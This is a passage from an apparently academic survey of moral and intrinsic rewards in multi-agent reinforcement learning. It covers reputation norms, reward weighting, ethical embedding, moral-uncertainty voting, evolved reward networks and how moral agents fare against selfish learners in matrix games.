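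Tit for Tat has the same weakness. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns exploiting each other until one of them makes another mistake.

A longer memory would help, but the number of states grows quickly, from four with one round to 16 with two and 1,024 with five. Memory also doesn't help an agent that has never met its partner. Human groups often need only a general opinion of whether someone is in good standing. This is the basis of indirect reciprocity, in which people cooperate with those who have a good reputation, whether or not they have dealt with them before.

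### Reputation as a summary of the past

In these models, a social norm is a rule for updating a player's reputation after each encounter, according to what the player did and the reputation of the person they did it to. If reputations are either good or bad, there are four cases to judge and so 16 possible norms. Three of them are particularly relevant here:

| What the player did | Image Score | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
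|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good player | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperated with a bad player | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defected against a good player | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defected against a bad player | Bad | Good | Good |

Image Score uses the same standard as the kindness agent. Simple Standing is close to the deontological rule, but it depends on whether the other player is in good standing rather than whether they cooperated last round. Stern Judging is stricter, since a player who helps a bad player also becomes bad.

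Simple Standing and Stern Judging both distinguish the two histories by using a single label in place of the missing round of memory. If A exploits B, who is in good standing, A becomes bad, and B stays good when it then defects against A. A now has no excuse to defect, because B is still good. If B had instead defected against a good A without provocation, B would have become bad, and A could have retaliated while staying good.

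The simplest way to use this in a moral reward would be to subtract ξ for defecting against a good player. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) used a different approach in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. They first asked whether selfish learners would cooperate just to protect their reputations. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs, 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes. Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by b, and a central authority assigned reputations by Stern Judging.

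The learners mostly defected. Even with a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent, and with a benefit of 5 Stern Judging did hardly better than a norm that labels everyone bad. Models in which players copy their more successful neighbours had predicted 70 to 75 per cent for the same norm and benefit. Anastassacos and colleagues explain that a good norm makes cooperation stable but leaves universal defection stable too. The reputation system therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, and individual learners, whose partners behave erratically at first, settle into the defection equilibrium.

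They then gave the agents an intrinsic reward based on "introspection":

$$R = \alpha U + (1-\alpha) S$$

Here U is the agent's payoff in the encounter and S is the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself. With a benefit of 5, two copies that cooperate get 4 each and two that defect get 0. If an agent meets another with the same reputation as its own, it would treat that agent and its copy the same way. Cooperating instead of defecting then lowers U by 1 and raises S by 4. Leaving aside effects on the agent's reputation, cooperation is worthwhile if the weight on S is above 1/5.

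This reward is something of a hybrid, because the rule about past actions is in the reputation system, while the reward itself uses only the agent's own real and imagined payoffs. It resembles the moral question of what would happen if everyone acted as you do.

Introspection raised cooperation to as much as 75 per cent with a benefit of 5. The best weight is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another. The paper also describes a higher α as more introspection, although in the printed formula it means less. The remaining failures came mostly from agents disagreeing about the labels. The game doesn't define "good" and "bad", so some agents learned to cooperate with players labelled good and others with players labelled bad, although either convention works if all agents share it.

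To settle the convention, Anastassacos and colleagues added players with a fixed strategy of cooperating only with good players. When these made up 20 per cent of the population, the others learned to cooperate reliably without any intrinsic reward. When the learners also used introspection, 5 per cent was enough to produce at least 90 per cent cooperation.

The task became much harder when a randomly chosen third player, rather than a central authority, judged each encounter. The agents had to learn how to judge as well as how to act, and they received no reward for judging. Cooperation reached 80 per cent only with introspection and a population in which half the agents were fixed reciprocators. Under those conditions, the learners settled on Image Score, rather than Stern Judging, about three quarters of the time. Image Score gives a player a bad name for every defection, so it doesn't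 distinguish punishment from aggression.

### Whether reputation needs a moral reward at all

Later work has cast doubt on the more pessimistic of these findings. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results from a population of 500 Q-learners that play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with random partners. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, the agents learned to cooperate with players in good standing and defect against the rest, even without an intrinsic reward.

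At first, agents that discriminate by reputation competed with agents that always defect. Once enough agents discriminated, the population moved rapidly to cooperation, and this took fewer discriminating agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Cooperation collapsed under the other norms tested, including Image Score. The collapse makes sense for Image Score, because a player who refuses to help a defector loses its own good reputation and is therefore penalized for discriminating. The fixed reciprocators in the 2021 experiment may have kept Image Score working there.

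Chiva Gil attributes the better results to the choice of learning algorithm and to what the agents observe. In this set-up, agents see their own reputation as well as their partner's, and some ways of updating the Q-values reached the tipping point more readily than others. If this is right, the failure in 2021 was partly due to the version of Q-learning used, and agents with a different learning algorithm might not have needed introspection.

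There is also a practical argument for doing without a moral reward. Installing one requires control over what each agent is trained to pursue, while a reputation system only has to publish information, which self-interested agents can use if it benefits them. Willis and colleagues make a similar case for contracts, and both arguments are strongest when many owners train their own agents. But someone still has to choose a norm and apply it, and so far Chiva Gil's learners have had a central judge that sees everything. Noisy or dishonest gossip is left for future work.

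Other recent papers use reputation to change the learning process instead of the reward. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) links reputation to how much agents explore. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation determines how much weight a learner gives to different sources of information, and cooperation increases without a direct incentive for cooperative acts. These agents have no moral preference in the sense used here, so cooperation among learners isn't by itself evidence of a moral reward.

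### Learning what to reciprocate

All the rules so far depend on someone having labelled one move "cooperate" and the other "defect". Eccles and colleagues wanted agents that could reciprocate in simulated worlds where kindness might consist of a long series of steps across a map. They trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" are selfish learners. "Imitators" receive the game reward plus an intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator:

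$$r_{\text{int}} = -\big(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\big)^2$$

N measures how nice an agent's behaviour has been so far, with older acts counting for less. The intrinsic reward is scaled to make up a fixed share of the imitator's total reward.

In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand. Their simplest game, Coins, has two players on a small grid where coins of two colours appear. Picking up any coin earns a reward of 1, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also reduces that player's reward by 2. Stealing a coin this way counts as −1 niceness. If the innovator has just stolen a coin and the imitator hasn't stolen any, the imitator's intrinsic reward is −(0 − (−1))² = −1. If the imitator immediately steals one back, the penalty nearly disappears.

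Unlike the deontological reward, this one penalizes the imitator for being nicer than its partner as well as for being nastier. The imitator therefore has a positive reason to retaliate, rather than being indifferent. But two imitators matched with each other would gain nothing from being nice together, since the penalty is also 0 if both are equally nasty.

In the other version, the imitator learns what niceness is. A neural network estimates the imitator's future reward twice, first from the innovator's situation alone and then from the situation and the innovator's action. The difference between the estimates is how much that action helped or harmed the imitator. The imitator then applies the same network to its own behaviour to judge how nice it is being to the innovator. In Coins, the network gave stealing an average score of −0.35 and gave nearly 0 to picking up one's own coin or none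 at all, so it identified the harmful act without a label. The method doesn't require access to the other player's rewards, but it assumes that both players are in the same position. It wouldn't work between an employer and an employee, for example, because what helps one might not help the other.

Both versions produced more cooperation than selfish learners did. Eccles and colleagues also tried groups of one innovator and four imitators in two larger games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and in Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. The innovator in Cleanup learned to lead regular trips to clean the river, and several imitators would join in. It did this out of self-interest, because the imitators would also have copied it if it hadn't cleaned. When the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the trained innovator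 and let them all continue learning, contributions soon fell.

That last result is good evidence that reciprocity sustained the cooperation. A further test removed the niceness reward and kept only a term that made imitators copy the innovator's typical actions. The agents then did no better than selfish ones. Cooperation depended on the imitators responding to the innovator's conduct within the same episode, which let the innovator learn that its behaviour had consequences.

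The imitators' responses were still rather unclear. An earlier method, approximate Markov Tit for Tat, first learns one fully cooperative policy and one fully selfish policy, then switches between them. In Coins, it achieved nearly perfect cooperation, which neither kind of imitator did. Eccles and colleagues think this is because the switching gives a clearer signal, in Axelrod's sense. But the method has to simulate the game in advance and treat cooperation as all or nothing, which is harder in worlds like Cleanup.

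### Learning which acts the group punishes

An imitator judges an act by whether it helps or harms the imitator, but many social norms concern acts that harm nobody in particular, or harm everyone slightly. People learn these norms by noticing what others disapprove of. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn in a similar way. Each agent learns separately but can see whenever one agent punishes another. It uses these punishments to train a classifier that separates approved from disapproved behaviour, and it has a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group.

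The intrinsic motivation here applies to punishing, and the agent isn't directly rewarded for cooperating or obeying the norm. But if most agents punish the same acts, those acts no longer improve an agent's game reward, so even an agent that maximizes only that reward has a reason to avoid them. Vinitsky and colleagues found that social norms emerged in groups containing these agents. They also point out that punishments may be the only public signal available when agents can't share their rewards or policies.

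The designer of a deontological agent decides what counts as wrong, whereas the designer of this agent decides only that it should side with the group. The norm then forbids whatever the group punishes, which could be free-riding but could equally be something harmless or even useful. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore describe the norms as only "potentially beneficial" and investigate when they help the group. A motivation to enforce norms can stabilise a bad norm as well as a good one, so a designer who wants a particular moral value still has to specify it somewhere.

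## Combining a moral reward with other rewards

An agent with the deontological reward gets the highest possible reward, 0, as long as it never defects against a cooperator. In a matrix game it still has to make a move every round, but an agent with more freedom could get the same reward by doing nothing. For example, a delivery robot that only loses points for hitting people can get the highest score by staying in its charger. An agent built to do a task also needs a reward for that task, and its designer has to decide how to combine the two rewards.

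Many designers add the moral reward to the agent's other rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, describes many systems that treat ethics as one more reward beside profit or efficiency, and others that subtract a penalty for unethical behaviour. Adding the rewards determines how much success at the task makes up for a given amount of wrongdoing.

### How large a penalty has to be

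Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives its game payoff minus the deontological penalty ξ. Ignoring later rounds, its rewards are:

| Other player's last move | Other player's current move | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 3 | 4 − ξ |
| Cooperated | Defects | 1 | 2 − ξ |
| Defected | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Defected | Defects | 1 | 2 |

Defecting always raises the agent's payoff by 1. If the other player cooperated last round, defecting also costs ξ, so the agent does better to cooperate when ξ is above 1. If the other player defected last round, there is no penalty and the agent defects. For any ξ above 1, the best policy is therefore to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as Tit for Tat does. The moral reward alone left the agent indifferent after a defection, and the game reward now breaks that tie. (Later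 experiments trained a language model on this same sum.)

An agent that takes later rounds into account may be more forgiving. Suppose it faces a Tit for Tat player that has just defected, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating from now on earns 1 in this round and 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, compared with 20 for defecting forever.

If the penalty ξ is below 1, the agent earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating. With a ξ of 0.5, exploiting earns 3.5 after the penalty and cooperating earns 3, so the agent breaks the rule whenever it can.

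The threshold of 1 comes from the payoffs. It is also 1 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where defecting never gains a player more than 1. But multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten would raise the gain from defecting to 10, and the ξ of 5 that Tennant and colleagues chose would no longer deter it. A payoff-based moral reward added to the agent's own payoff doesn't have this problem. Both terms in the reward p + wq grow by the same factor, so the threshold for w stays at 1/2.

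A designer who doesn't know the payoffs could pick a very large penalty ξ. This works in a matrix game, where the agent can always avoid the penalty. But in an environment where the agent may break a rule by accident, such a penalty could make it avoid useful work that carries a small risk of breaking the rule.

### Mixing equality and kindness

Two moral rewards can also conflict with each other. Tennant and colleagues built a mixed agent that combines the equality reward, here called E, with a bonus for cooperating:

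$$r = \begin{cases} \beta E + (1-\beta) & \text{if the agent cooperates} \\ \beta E & \text{if it defects} \end{cases}$$

The weight β runs from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only equality). The researchers scaled the kindness bonus down from 5 to 1 to give both parts the same range.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, E is 1 when the players make the same move and 0.4 when they don't. Against a cooperator, the mixed agent gets β + (1 − β) = 1 for cooperating and 0.4β for defecting, so it always prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, it gets 0.4β + (1 − β) = 1 − 0.6β for cooperating and β for defecting, so it prefers to cooperate when 1 − 0.6β > β, or β < 1/1.6 = 0.625. Cooperation is therefore dominant below this value, and above it the agent prefers to match the other player's move.

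Tennant and colleagues tested β at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 against a selfish learner. According to the calculation, the agent should let itself be exploited when β is 0.6 or lower and defend itself when β is 0.8 or 1. However, they report that the agent avoided exploitation only when β was above 0.8, contrary to the calculation for 0.8, and that it then behaved much like a pure equality agent.

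The paper doesn't discuss this difference, but the learning process may explain it. The selfish opponent begins by choosing at random. While it does, the mixed agent's average reward is 1 − 0.3β for cooperating and 0.7β for defecting, so cooperating is better at every β below 1. The agent learns to cooperate early, and may not have time to unlearn it once the opponent settles on defection. In the same experiments, some pure equality agents needed more than 10,000 rounds to settle on a policy.

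The scale of the bonus also matters. If the researchers had left it at 5, cooperation would have been dominant up to a β of 5/5.6, or about 0.89. That would fit the reported results better, although they report rescaling it. Either way, a β of 0.5 gives the two virtues equal importance only in the units the designer has chosen.

### Computing a sufficient weight

For a game with two moves, a designer can find the threshold on paper. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) automated the calculation for larger problems in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, using a method they call ethical embedding. They start with an agent that has an individual reward R₀ for its task, and describe a moral value in two parts. A set of norms states what the agent must or must not do, and each violation adds −1 to a normative reward R_N. A second function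 rates how praiseworthy actions are, so that good deeds beyond what the norms require add up to 1 to an evaluative reward R_E.

The agent learns from a single sum:

$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

The method searches for the smallest ethical weight wₑ at which every optimal policy is "ethical-optimal". Such a policy never violates a norm, earns as much praise as possible, and does as well at the task as those two requirements allow. Setting ξ above 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple case of the same idea, with one norm, no praise and no later rounds.

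Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method in a public civility game. Two agents are on their way to work, and garbage blocks the path of the one that learns. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for any other step. Hitting the other agent violates the norm, and using the bin earns a reward of 1 as praise. The other agent behaves in a fixed way, with some randomness at the start.

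The algorithm first computes which policies are optimal for at least one positive weight. There are three, shown with their discounted values:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when wₑ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws garbage without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hits the other agent, but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

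It then compares the two policies with the highest ethical values. The always-bin policy has 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 less task value than the other and 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 more ethical value, so the weight must exceed 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. With a weight of 7.1, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to use the bin within 1,500 episodes.

The guarantee behind this result requires a finite environment, norms that don't contradict one another, and at least one policy that satisfies all the norms while earning the most praise possible. An unethical policy may do better at the task, but in a finite environment a large enough weight on the moral reward can always overcome that advantage. With continuous choices this can fail, as it did in the tragedy of the commons.

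Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner finds an optimal policy. This could be hard if the designer uses the smallest possible weight. At a weight of 7.1, the always-bin policy is worth 2.294 in total and the next best is worth 2.282. Q-learning found the difference in a small game, but a neural network that only estimates values might easily miss it. A larger weight would widen the gap.

The result is fairly transparent, because anyone can read the norms and check at which weights the behaviour would change. But the weight of 7 reflects only what was needed to outweigh the reward for this task, not how important civility is. A more rewarding destination would require a higher weight. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and keeps the rewards separate, as a list of numbers, so that ethical trade-offs stay explicit.

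### Embedding with several agents

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the method to groups of agents. The aim is an "ethical equilibrium", in which every agent puts a shared ethical objective before its own. The process splits the group problem into one problem per agent, so each agent can learn its part independently.

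Researchers tested a moral reward in a game where agents gather apples to survive, but some are better at gathering than others. They added a donation box where agents could give or take apples, and rewarded beneficent behaviour. Independent Q-learners learned when to donate and when to take, and survived despite their unequal abilities.

This version focuses on environments where the ethical objective requires only some of the agents to act, as when a single passer-by can rescue a drowning person. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fit if the objective is mutual cooperation, because both players have to cooperate. The exact method was also limited to small problems, so Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed an approximate version that uses neural networks and tested it in a larger gathering game.

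### Good on average

A weighted sum applies the same penalty to every violation. Raising the penalty can make violations rarer, but a weighted sum can't express a preference such as "one is tolerable, two are not". This limitation matters when a designer has to tolerate some violations. Ethical embedding avoids it by requiring the highest possible ethical value, which some weight always achieves under its conditions.

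Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight or hunt creatures. They defined three kinds of violation: killing harmless animals, cutting more than eight units of wood in an episode, and killing hostile creatures that were too far away to be a threat. Each violation earned the agent more points in the game.

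They compared fixed penalties, weighted sums with a range of weights, and two methods with a stated limit on violations. During training, one of these two methods raises the penalty when the average number of violations per episode is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right scale for the penalty, but this method controls only the average. The other method applies the limit within each episode, so the agent gets almost no credit for its game score once it exceeds the limit.

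All the methods offered about the same trade-off between average score and average violations, but they differed in the worst tenth of episodes. With a limit of one violation and similar average scores, those episodes averaged 1.04 violations under the per-episode method, 1.14 under the self-adjusting penalty and 2.20 under the weighted sum. The per-episode agent could also observe its running total of violations, so the researchers tested whether this explained the difference by giving a weighted-sum agent the same information. They concluded that the difference came from the objective, not the extra information. Each setting had only three training runs, but the result is a good reason not to judge a combined reward by averages alone, because good behavior in one episode does not undo the killing of a creature in another.

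### Voting between moral theories

So far, the designer has known which moral value to add. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) consider a designer who finds several moral theories plausible and gives each a credence, a probability that it is correct. The obvious solution is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results.

In the running example, changing the units of the payoffs can change the agent's choice, even though the units have no moral importance. Suppose an agent faces a defector and gives equal credence to total welfare and to equality. Cooperating scores 5 for welfare and 0.4 for equality, an average of 2.7. Defecting scores 4 and 1, an average of 2.5, so the agent cooperates. If the same payoffs are expressed in units ten times as large, the welfare scores fall to 0.5 and 0.4, but the equality scores stay the same.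 Cooperating then averages 0.45 and defecting 0.7, so the agent defects.

Ecoffet and Lehman argue that some theories, such as utilitarianism and deontology, may have no common scale. They propose a principle of "proportional say", under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They developed two voting systems to implement it.

In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the episode. At every step, it can cast votes for or against each action. The program weights each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The learners train against one another, so they learn to vote tactically.

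Variance voting removes the tactics. The program estimates the long-run value Q of each action under each theory, subtracts the theory's average μ for that state, and divides by σ, a measure of how widely the theory's values typically vary between actions. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. With two theories, whose credences are C₁ and C₂, the total for an action a is:

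$$C_1\,\frac{Q_1(a)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + C_2\,\frac{Q_2(a)-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}$$

The program calculates σ across all the states the agent encounters, so a theory still has more influence than usual when the stakes are unusually high by that theory's standards.

The experiments used small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Here, utilitarianism counts all harms, while deontology counts only those the agent causes. With Nash voting, the theory with more credence won regardless of X, because each learner used its whole budget on its preferred action. With variance voting, the agent became more willing to divert the trolley as X rose.

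A second test added a middle option, so the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. Pushing is best under utilitarianism and doing nothing is best under deontology, but diverting is a reasonable compromise. With variance voting, the agent chose to divert when its credences in the two theories were close. With Nash voting, it almost never did.

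Variance voting failed a third test, in which the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Both theories rank doomsday last and the agent never chose it, but its presence changed the agent's other choices. For example, suppose X is always 5 and utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6. With two options, each theory's scores differ by 2 after scaling, so utilitarianism wins by 1.2 to 0.8 and the agent diverts the trolley. Doomsday scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Adding it raises σ so much that the difference between the original options shrinks to about 0.03 for utilitarianism, but only to about 0.22 for deontology. Deontology now wins, so the agent does nothing and lets five people be hit. Nash voting doesn't have this problem.

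No voting rule of this kind can avoid every such flaw. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting system can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives unless one voter dictates the outcome. Nash voting was also often unstable in training.

The credences are still easy to inspect, and a designer can change them without retraining the agent. But it is harder to see how the agent trades one theory off against another. Once the values of σ settle, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is about C/σ. The designer chooses the credence C, but σ depends on the situations the agent encounters in training and the options it has there. Nash voting has no fixed weights to inspect, because each theory's influence at a given moment depends on how much its learner has chosen to spend.

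### Evolving the reward

An automatic search can also choose the formula. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind took this approach in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, using the games Cleanup and Harvest with five players. They added the output of a very small neural network, the reward network, to each agent's game reward. In the more successful version, the network's inputs were running totals of each player's recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less.

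Each agent learned how to act by reinforcement learning, using its current reward network. On a slower timescale, an evolutionary algorithm copied the more successful reward networks and made small random changes to them.

The results depended on how the algorithm selected reward networks. In one design, each agent had its own network, which the algorithm selected by that agent's game reward. These networks brought no improvement in Cleanup and only a moderate one in Harvest, and the evolved rewards tended to be selfish. In the other design, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, which the algorithm selected by the group's total reward, while still selecting the rest of each agent by individual reward.

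The shared networks solved both dilemmas. Without any reward network, groups in Cleanup earned a total reward of about 0, because nobody kept the river clean. With shared networks, groups did as well as earlier agents with a handwritten aversion to inequality. Individual networks could succeed only if the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another, which requires a reliable measure of who is cooperative. The shared networks worked with random partners, but they needed accurate information about every player's rewards, which agents outside a simulation may not have.

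An evolved reward can suit a game in ways a designer might not anticipate, but people have to work out afterwards what it rewards. Wang and colleagues examined the final weights and concluded that in Cleanup, agents needed only to find other players' rewards intrinsically rewarding. The Harvest network was more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, and they suggest that it may have kept players from taking too many apples. They could offer even this tentative interpretation partly because the network had only two hidden units.

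The designers still made a moral choice when they selected networks by the group's total reward. This is the utilitarian standard, although no agent received the total as its own reward. A reader can easily inspect that standard but can't tell from it what preferences the agents will develop, and those preferences differed between the two games.

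## What moral learners do when they meet selfish ones

A designer can calculate which move a moral reward favours against a cooperator or a defector, but this is less useful for predicting what happens when the other player is also learning, from a different reward. Tennant and colleagues (2023) studied six types of agent, pairing each type with every other type and with a copy of itself: the selfish learner, the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents, and a mixed agent that weights equality and kindness equally.

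That makes 21 pairings in each of the three games. Each percentage below is the share of a pairing's 100 runs with a given outcome in the last of the 10,000 rounds, when the agents had stopped making random moves.

### Results for pairs

The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents ended up behaving almost identically, so the table groups them as "cooperative types".

| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
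|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative types | Both cooperate 100% | Both cooperate 100% | Both cooperate 100% |
| Selfish learner and cooperative type | Selfish learner exploits 100% | Both cooperate over 40%, selfish learner exploits 56–57% | Both cooperate over 55%, selfish learner exploits up to 43% |
| Two selfish learners | Both defect 100% | Both cooperate 21%, both defect at most 25% | Both defect 36% |
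| Selfish learner and equality agent | Both defect 100% | Both cooperate 34%, both defect at most 25% | Both cooperate 45%, both defect 42% |
| Two equality agents | Both defect 50% | Both defect 40% | Both defect 48% |
| Equality agent and cooperative type | Equality agent exploits 15–20% | No separate figure | Both cooperate 83%, equality agent exploits 13% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative types never defected against anyone. With each other, they earned 3 per round. With a selfish learner, they earned 1 and the selfish learner earned 4, in every run. The equality half of the mixed agent's reward did not protect it, and its results were essentially the same as the kindness agent's. Tennant and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which other types of agent had exploited learners with prosocial rewards.

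The equality agent was the only moral type that defended itself against selfish learners. It always ended in mutual defection with them and so earned 2 instead of 1. But it also exploited some of the cooperative agents it met, which no other moral type did in any game.

### Why the other games look milder

Selfish learners treated moral agents better in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, partly because the incentives in those games are different. Some of the improvement probably also comes from unfinished learning.

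In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish learner earns more by defecting even early in training, when its partner moves at random. Against a random partner in the Volunteer's Dilemma, cooperating earns (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 on average and defecting earns (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. The averages are also equal in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 and defecting earns (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. In these two games, the selfish learner therefore has no clear reason to prefer either move until its partner starts to favour one, and by then the learner is making fewer random moves itself.

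In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish player whose partner has learned to cooperate every time earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. The selfish learner therefore failed to find its best reply in the 40-odd per cent of runs that ended in mutual cooperation. With more training, it might well have exploited its partner more often.

In the Stag Hunt, deserting a loyal partner earns 4 and staying earns 5, so a selfish learner that exploits a cooperator also lowers its own payoff. It still did this in up to 43 per cent of runs. But when Tennant and colleagues paired it with a fixed player that cooperated from the first round, it learned to cooperate in every run. The moral agents' random moves early in training seem to have made the selfish learner less likely to cooperate with them. This explanation is an inference from the payoffs, because the study reports longer runs only for the equality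 agent.

### Three ways to measure the outcome

Besides the moves, the study measured three outcomes for each pair: the total payoff, the equality of the two payoffs and the lower of the two. All three accumulate over the whole run, including the early random rounds. The utilitarian agent receives the total as its reward, and the equality agent receives the equality measure.

When a selfish learner exploits a moral one, total welfare can rise while the lowest payoff falls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish learner and a utilitarian agent together earn 5 per round once their behaviour has settled, while two selfish learners earn 4. But the lower payoff is 1 in the mixed pair and 2 in the selfish pair. Replacing one of two selfish learners with a utilitarian agent therefore benefits only the remaining selfish learner.

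Pairs drawn from the four cooperative types did best on all three measures in all three games. The deontological and kindness agents matched the utilitarian agent's total payoff, although their rewards don't depend on payoffs. The equality agent produced less equality than the other moral types, even though it was rewarded only for equality.

### Two explanations for the equality agent

Tennant and colleagues attribute the equality agent's exploitation of others to slow learning. In its last 20 moves against a utilitarian agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it switched between cooperation and defection in 11 per cent of runs and defected throughout in 9 per cent. Its partner was cooperating, so each defection gave it a reward of 0.4, when cooperating would have given it 1. When they extended the runs to 50,000 rounds, the exploitation disappeared, and the agent learned to cooperate fully with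 utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents.

The arithmetic supports this account. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the equality agent's average reward is 0.4 + 0.6p for cooperating and 1 − 0.6p for defecting. At the start, p is 1/2 and both averages are 0.7. Halfway through a run, a partner that has learned to cooperate still makes random moves half the time, so p is 0.75 and the averages are 0.85 and 0.55. The evidence that cooperating earns more reward only becomes strong as exploration nears its end, and a run five times as long gives the agent five times as many chances to act on it.

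But slow learning can't explain why two equality agents ended in mutual defection half the time. Mutual defection earns them the full reward, just as mutual cooperation does, so a pair that has settled on defection has no incentive to change, however long the run. Slow learning also can't explain why an equality agent defects against a selfish learner, because the equality agent's best reply is to match the other player's move.

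In an appendix, the researchers report that longer training led to full cooperation on all runs, but the figure captions limit this claim to the three cooperative partners. More training may therefore not remove all of the equality agent's defection. Results with fixed opponents also fit the second explanation. Against Tit for Tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent ended in mutual defection in half the runs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it ended in mutual defection in every run against a player that always defected, although volunteering would have given both players a higher payoff.

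### Letting agents choose partners

When agents are paired for 10,000 rounds, a moral agent cannot leave a selfish partner. At the end of the 2023 paper, Tennant and colleagues suggested letting agents choose their partners. They expected utilitarian agents to do well, since such agents earn more moral reward with cooperators. They were less sure about equality agents, which sometimes exploit their partners and might drive others away.

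The partner selection mechanism came from Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents were all selfish and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for an agent that defected against a cooperator, who got 0. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of every other agent and picked one of them, who couldn't refuse. The two then played a single round. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves.

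With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. With partner choice, they also defected at first, because they hadn't yet learned whom to pick. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at finding cooperators, and exploited them. From about 5,000 episodes, more of them learned to answer defection with defection, which made exploitation less profitable. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and the most common strategy was Tit for Tat.

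Partner choice didn't achieve this alone. Agents that always cooperated earned the most during the third phase, but Anastassacos and colleagues argue that they could do so only because the Tit for Tat players kept defectors in check. Agents that had just punished a defector were also less likely to be chosen in the next episode, because others could see only their last move and couldn't tell retaliation from any other defection.

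### A population of nine types

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, used the same payoffs and a similar mechanism, but different rewards. They kept the selfish learner and four moral types, dropped the mixed agent, and added an antisocial opposite of each moral type. The anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff. The malicious deontological agent earns ξ for defecting against a player who cooperated last time. The inequality agent earns more the further apart the payoffs are, and the aggression agent earns ξ whenever it defects.

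The network for choosing partners learned from the reward that the agent then received in the game. An agent will therefore come to prefer partners who help it earn a high reward under its own formula, whether or not they also raise its game payoff. The table shows the best reward each type of agent can get in one round from a partner who cooperates and from one who defects, assuming the partner repeats its last move.

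| Type | Reward | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | Sum of payoffs | 6 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a cooperator | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | Equality of payoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 |
| Anti-utilitarian | Minus the sum | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a cooperator | 5 | 0 |
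| Inequality | Inequality of payoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting | 5 | 5 |

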